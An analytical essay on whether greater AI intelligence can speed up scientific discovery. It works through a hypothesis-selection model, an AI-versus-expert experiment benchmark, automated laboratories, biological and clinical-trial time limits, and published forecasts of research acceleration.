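Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tried to calculate how much intelligence can speed up discovery. In his model, a scientist has a list of hypotheses, and a fraction r of them are productive. The scientist's selection skill, β, is the probability of picking out a productive hypothesis deliberately. The rest of the time, the scientist picks at random. The chance that a test succeeds is therefore

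π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

and a more intelligent scientist finds productive hypotheses faster by a factor of

M = π(β_high) ÷ π(β_low)

If two scientists have skills of 0.9 and 0.1, and 10% of hypotheses are productive, their chances of success per test are 0.91 and 0.19. M, the ratio of these chances, is about 4.8. The better scientist needs an average of 1.1 tests per success, and the other needs 5.3. As productive hypotheses become rarer, M approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9, but can't exceed it. If every hypothesis is productive, M is 1 and skill makes no difference.

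Luuk also ran simulations in which scientists can test some hypotheses only after confirming others. He set the time for each test at 1 unit in a digital domain, such as software, and 100 units in a physical one. The table shows the average time scientists took to make every improvement they could find.

| Selection skill (β) | Digital domain | Physical domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.009 | 575 | 54,272 |
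| 0.1 | 90.3 | 8,753 |
| 0.9 | 10.5 | 979 |
| 1 (perfect) | 9.4 | 902 |

Luuk finds that a perfect selector needs only about nine tests in either domain, while someone with a skill of 0.1 needs about 88 in the physical one. If each test takes a week, perfect selection cuts the time from 20 months to nine weeks. Luuk emphasises that even the perfect selector needs 902 units in the physical domain, compared with 9.4 in the digital one, but nearly all of that difference comes from his choice to make physical tests take 100 times as long.

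These figures don't support the claim that intelligence can reduce the time only slightly. The size of the reduction also depends on a number nobody has measured, and Luuk chose the values of β instead of estimating them from real scientists. If the ordinary scientist's skill were 0.009, the perfect selector would be 60 times as fast.

Approval delays reduce the advantage of better selection. Luuk represented approval procedures in the physical domain by making tests at ten pivotal steps take five times as long, and the advantage of a skill of 0.9 over 0.1 fell from 8.9 to 5.5. In the digital domain, a twentyfold delay cut it from 8.6 to 2.8. The better selector loses more because it wastes little time, so a fixed delay is a larger share of its total.

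In this model, intelligence affects only which hypothesis a scientist tries next. That leaves out cases like the clinic, where nobody could guess which sample was infected. Every selector would have the same one in 1,000 chance with each test, so M would be 1, yet testing mixed samples finds the infected one about 50 times as fast. Luuk accepts that a real experiment can inform a scientist about many hypotheses at once. He replies that the perfect selector already needs almost the smallest possible number of experiments, but this is true only if each experiment can confirm no more than one hypothesis.

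Luuk calls the fixed test time his strongest assumption. He argues that scientists would have to develop and check any faster method before relying on it, which also takes experiments. But they only need to do this once. Suppose a project needs 50 tests that take a week each. If ten weeks of work produces an instrument that does each test in a day, the project takes about 17 weeks instead of 50.

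Luuk points out that the model is also too generous because it assumes a perfect selector, who knows which hypotheses will succeed before testing them. Nobody with incomplete knowledge could do that. His formula is therefore a sound limit on the value of better guessing, but not on the value of intelligence.

### AI models against human experts

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments compared with people, using eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as training a language model or choosing the data for it. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a second AI, the same one every time, wrote the code, ran it and reported the result. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and compared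 the models with the best human attempt.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those best attempts, so it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The plausible range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. In a project where experiments take 60% of the time, infinitely fast thinking combined with this efficiency would make the work 3.8 times as fast, compared with 1.67 times from infinitely fast thinking alone.

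The models' efficiency by this measure, meaning how few experiments they need to reach a good result, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months. The quality of their final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period.

Predicting an experiment's result can make it unnecessary to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs, given the results that came before each one. They also repeated 24 experiments nine times each to estimate the noise floor, which is the error that even a perfect predictor would have. The models have closed about half the gap between the error from simply guessing that the score won't change and the noise floor. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by about 2030. But the test covers experiments similar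 to ones the model has just seen, and a surprising result would be harder to predict.

The models were worse than the best experts at dealing with noise. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Better training seems able to fix this mistake, since avoiding it takes no special insight.

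The results may not carry over to other sciences, because all the experiments were software and scoring a result usually took less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the effect. They also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no truly new component in them or in the experts' submissions. This doesn't suggest that the models are behind people, but the comparison provides little evidence about inventing something unfamiliar.

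### Automated laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, a computer chooses experiments and robots carry them out. Most use a method called Bayesian optimisation, which works roughly like this:

1. Run a few experiments spread across the possible conditions.
2. Fit a model that predicts the result for every untried condition and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Pick a condition that looks promising, or uncertain enough to be worth a try.
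4. Run the experiment, update the model and repeat.

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected results from dozens of studies of laboratories in which an algorithm chooses the experiments. In the median case, the algorithm needed a sixth as many experiments as the method it was compared with to reach the same performance. The reduction ranged from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 100, and tended to be larger when there were more conditions to adjust.

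In most of the studies, however, the comparison was with choosing experiments at random. If 1% of conditions are good enough, it takes 69 randomly chosen experiments to have an even chance of finding one, and a sixfold reduction brings that down to about 12. A competent chemist wouldn't choose at random, so the reduction compared with human scientists is probably smaller.

The few direct comparisons with people are more informative. In one, 50 expert chemists and an algorithm tried to improve the yield of the same reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, presumably because they knew some chemistry and the algorithm didn't. By the 15th experiment the algorithm was ahead on average, and within 50 it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. In a much simpler search for the best temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm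 needed ten. An AI that started with the chemists' knowledge and then searched as systematically as the algorithm would probably beat both.

Adesiji and colleagues also simulated noisy measurements. In the most complicated search problems, noise greatly increased the number of experiments the algorithm needed to reach its largest advantage over random choice. The commenter's worry about noise is justified for these problems, although someone with a laboratory can address the noise.

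OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and had it improve a method for making protein without living cells. According to their paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the cost per gram fell 40% below the best previous result, and each litre yielded 27% more protein. R&D World reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments over six months. These results are good evidence that robots let a laboratory do more experiments, but much weaker evidence that better reasoning reduces the number needed.

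In Google's aptamer project, AI agents designed about 1,000 short DNA strands per round over three rounds. Each round took about ten days and cost roughly $3 per strand. The traditional method starts with at least ten trillion random molecules and narrows them down over 8 to 15 rounds. This comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, because their entirely new designs for one target, thrombin, bound only weakly, and the strongest binders were improved versions of known sequences.

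The agents in that project also learned many things from a single round, which Luuk's model doesn't allow for. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* describes how an agent noticed in the second round's data that 97% of the strands that stuck to the wrong things folded into the same four-stranded shape. The agents then mostly stopped using that shape in strands meant to bind the protein myoglobin. In the next round, the share of binders that attached only to myoglobin rose from 19% to 72%.

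Robots can also produce wrong answers quickly. A-Lab, an automated laboratory, makes inorganic materials and automatically checks whether each attempt has worked. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that in January 2026 A-Lab's scientists published a correction to their claims about what the laboratory had made and how new the materials were. Bisht and colleagues point out that an attempt to make a material can take months, and that someone must then interpret the result before it counts as evidence. If the interpretation is wrong, every later choice that relies on it will be worse.

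### Growth, ageing and human trials

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes slow iteration as the bottleneck in much of life science, and automated laboratories as the way to remove it. That is a fair description for cell-free methods, but when an experiment requires growing cells, automation doesn't shorten the time they take to grow.

A bacterium such as *E. coli* can divide about every 20 minutes, so one cell becomes a million in under seven hours. Human cells in a dish divide about once a day, so the same growth takes about 20 days. A scientist can often shorten the wait. Starting with 1,000 human cells instead of one saves ten days. Using bacteria instead might also save time, if the answer carries over to people.

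Experiments on ageing are harder to shorten. Laboratory mice live for two or three years, so it takes about that long to find out whether a drug extends their lives, and in people it would take decades. The usual solution is to measure something that changes sooner. Regulators approve HIV drugs based on the amount of virus in patients' blood, which drops within weeks, rather than waiting to see who falls ill. But they could adopt that measure only because earlier studies had followed patients long enough to show that it predicts illness. An AI might find early signs of ageing in existing records, and if those records cover whole lifetimes, some of the follow-up needed to test those signs has already been done.

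More volunteers can shorten some trials of medicines. Suppose 1% of people catch a disease each month, and a vaccine trial needs 150 cases to reach a conclusion. With 1,000 volunteers that takes about 15 months, and with 15,000 it takes one. Adding volunteers doesn't help if the treatment needs a year to have an effect. Volunteers are also limited. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that trials often end late or early because too few patients join, and that AI could make this worse, since treatments tailored to small groups leave fewer suitable patients for each trial.

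Better drugs would help more. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that trials are slow largely because many drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a lot of evidence. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many. Intelligence that improves the drug therefore shortens the trial. It helps less with safety testing, because a rare or delayed side effect takes as many patients and as long to appear however well the drug works.

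Some experiments are slow because the equipment doesn't exist yet. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012, and Luuk uses this delay to show that theory has to wait for confirmation. Much of the delay came from the lack of a powerful enough accelerator. A superintelligence might design one sooner, and robots might build it faster, but it would still be an enormous construction project that is hard to hide.

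Some experiments have become much cheaper, while others have become more expensive. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by a factor of thousands, while the cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years. Sequencing became cheaper because engineers could redesign the instruments, but much of the cost of a drug comes from trials in people, which engineers can't improve in the same way.

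### How much faster science could become

DeBardeleben expects reasoning to become so abundant that other things limit science, a change he calls the "scarcity inversion". He imagines a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to cut them to 40. The laboratory chooses six to make, but the instrument's schedule has room for only two. He accepts that clever agents would also make experiments easier to choose and check, though they still couldn't supply the missing measurements.

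He is probably right about which resource would run short, but that doesn't determine how fast science would move. If the simulations are good, the two compositions that get tested may be the right ones, and the project could finish early despite limited access to the instrument. Closed-loop laboratories would also ease the shortage for standardised work, as DeBardeleben says, though much less for unique observations or very large facilities.

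Amodei starts from a similar list of obstacles but is more optimistic. He considers how scarce data, the speed of the physical world, and people's willingness to permit things may limit the returns to intelligence. His example of scarce data is particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. Even so, he predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He argues that much of the past progress came from a small number of new tools and techniques, and that intelligence would eventually make it possible to work around many of the obstacles.

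*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar figure of a century of progress in a decade for technology as a whole. Forethought estimates that this would take roughly a thousandfold increase in research effort, allowing for discoveries getting harder and researchers duplicating one another's work. It then multiplies this by ten to account for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in its conservative scenario, research effort grows ten millionfold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, which looks comfortably more than enough.

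The factor of ten is an assumption, though, and a lot depends on it. If experiments take 60% of the time and nothing can shorten them, a ten-millionfold increase in thinking still makes research only 1.67 times as fast. Forethought responds that thinking can partly replace experiments. Researchers could reuse old data, simulate more and spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most useful experiments. They could also run more experiments in parallel, at first with human workers and later with robots.

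A tenfold speedup is more plausible than it may sound. With infinitely fast thinking, a project that is 60% experiments would finish ten times as fast if the experiments took a sixth of the time. Opus 5.5's advantage over the best human attempts is already more than a third of that sixfold reduction, though only in software, and parallel work or faster instruments could supply much of the rest. For a drug like rentosertib, where the work before human trials took only about a seventh of the total time, the trials would have to run between eight and nine times as fast to reach the same speedup. That is much harder to believe for a disease that develops slowly.

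Forethought also argues that science as a whole could make a century of progress in a decade even if a slow field such as medicine made none, provided that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields advanced fast enough. This is reasonable for a forecast about technology in general, but it doesn't help to forecast a particular invention. A nanomachine that needs 20 rounds of experiments, each a month long, takes at least 20 months, however fast mathematics advances, unless someone finds a way to reduce the number of rounds or shorten them.
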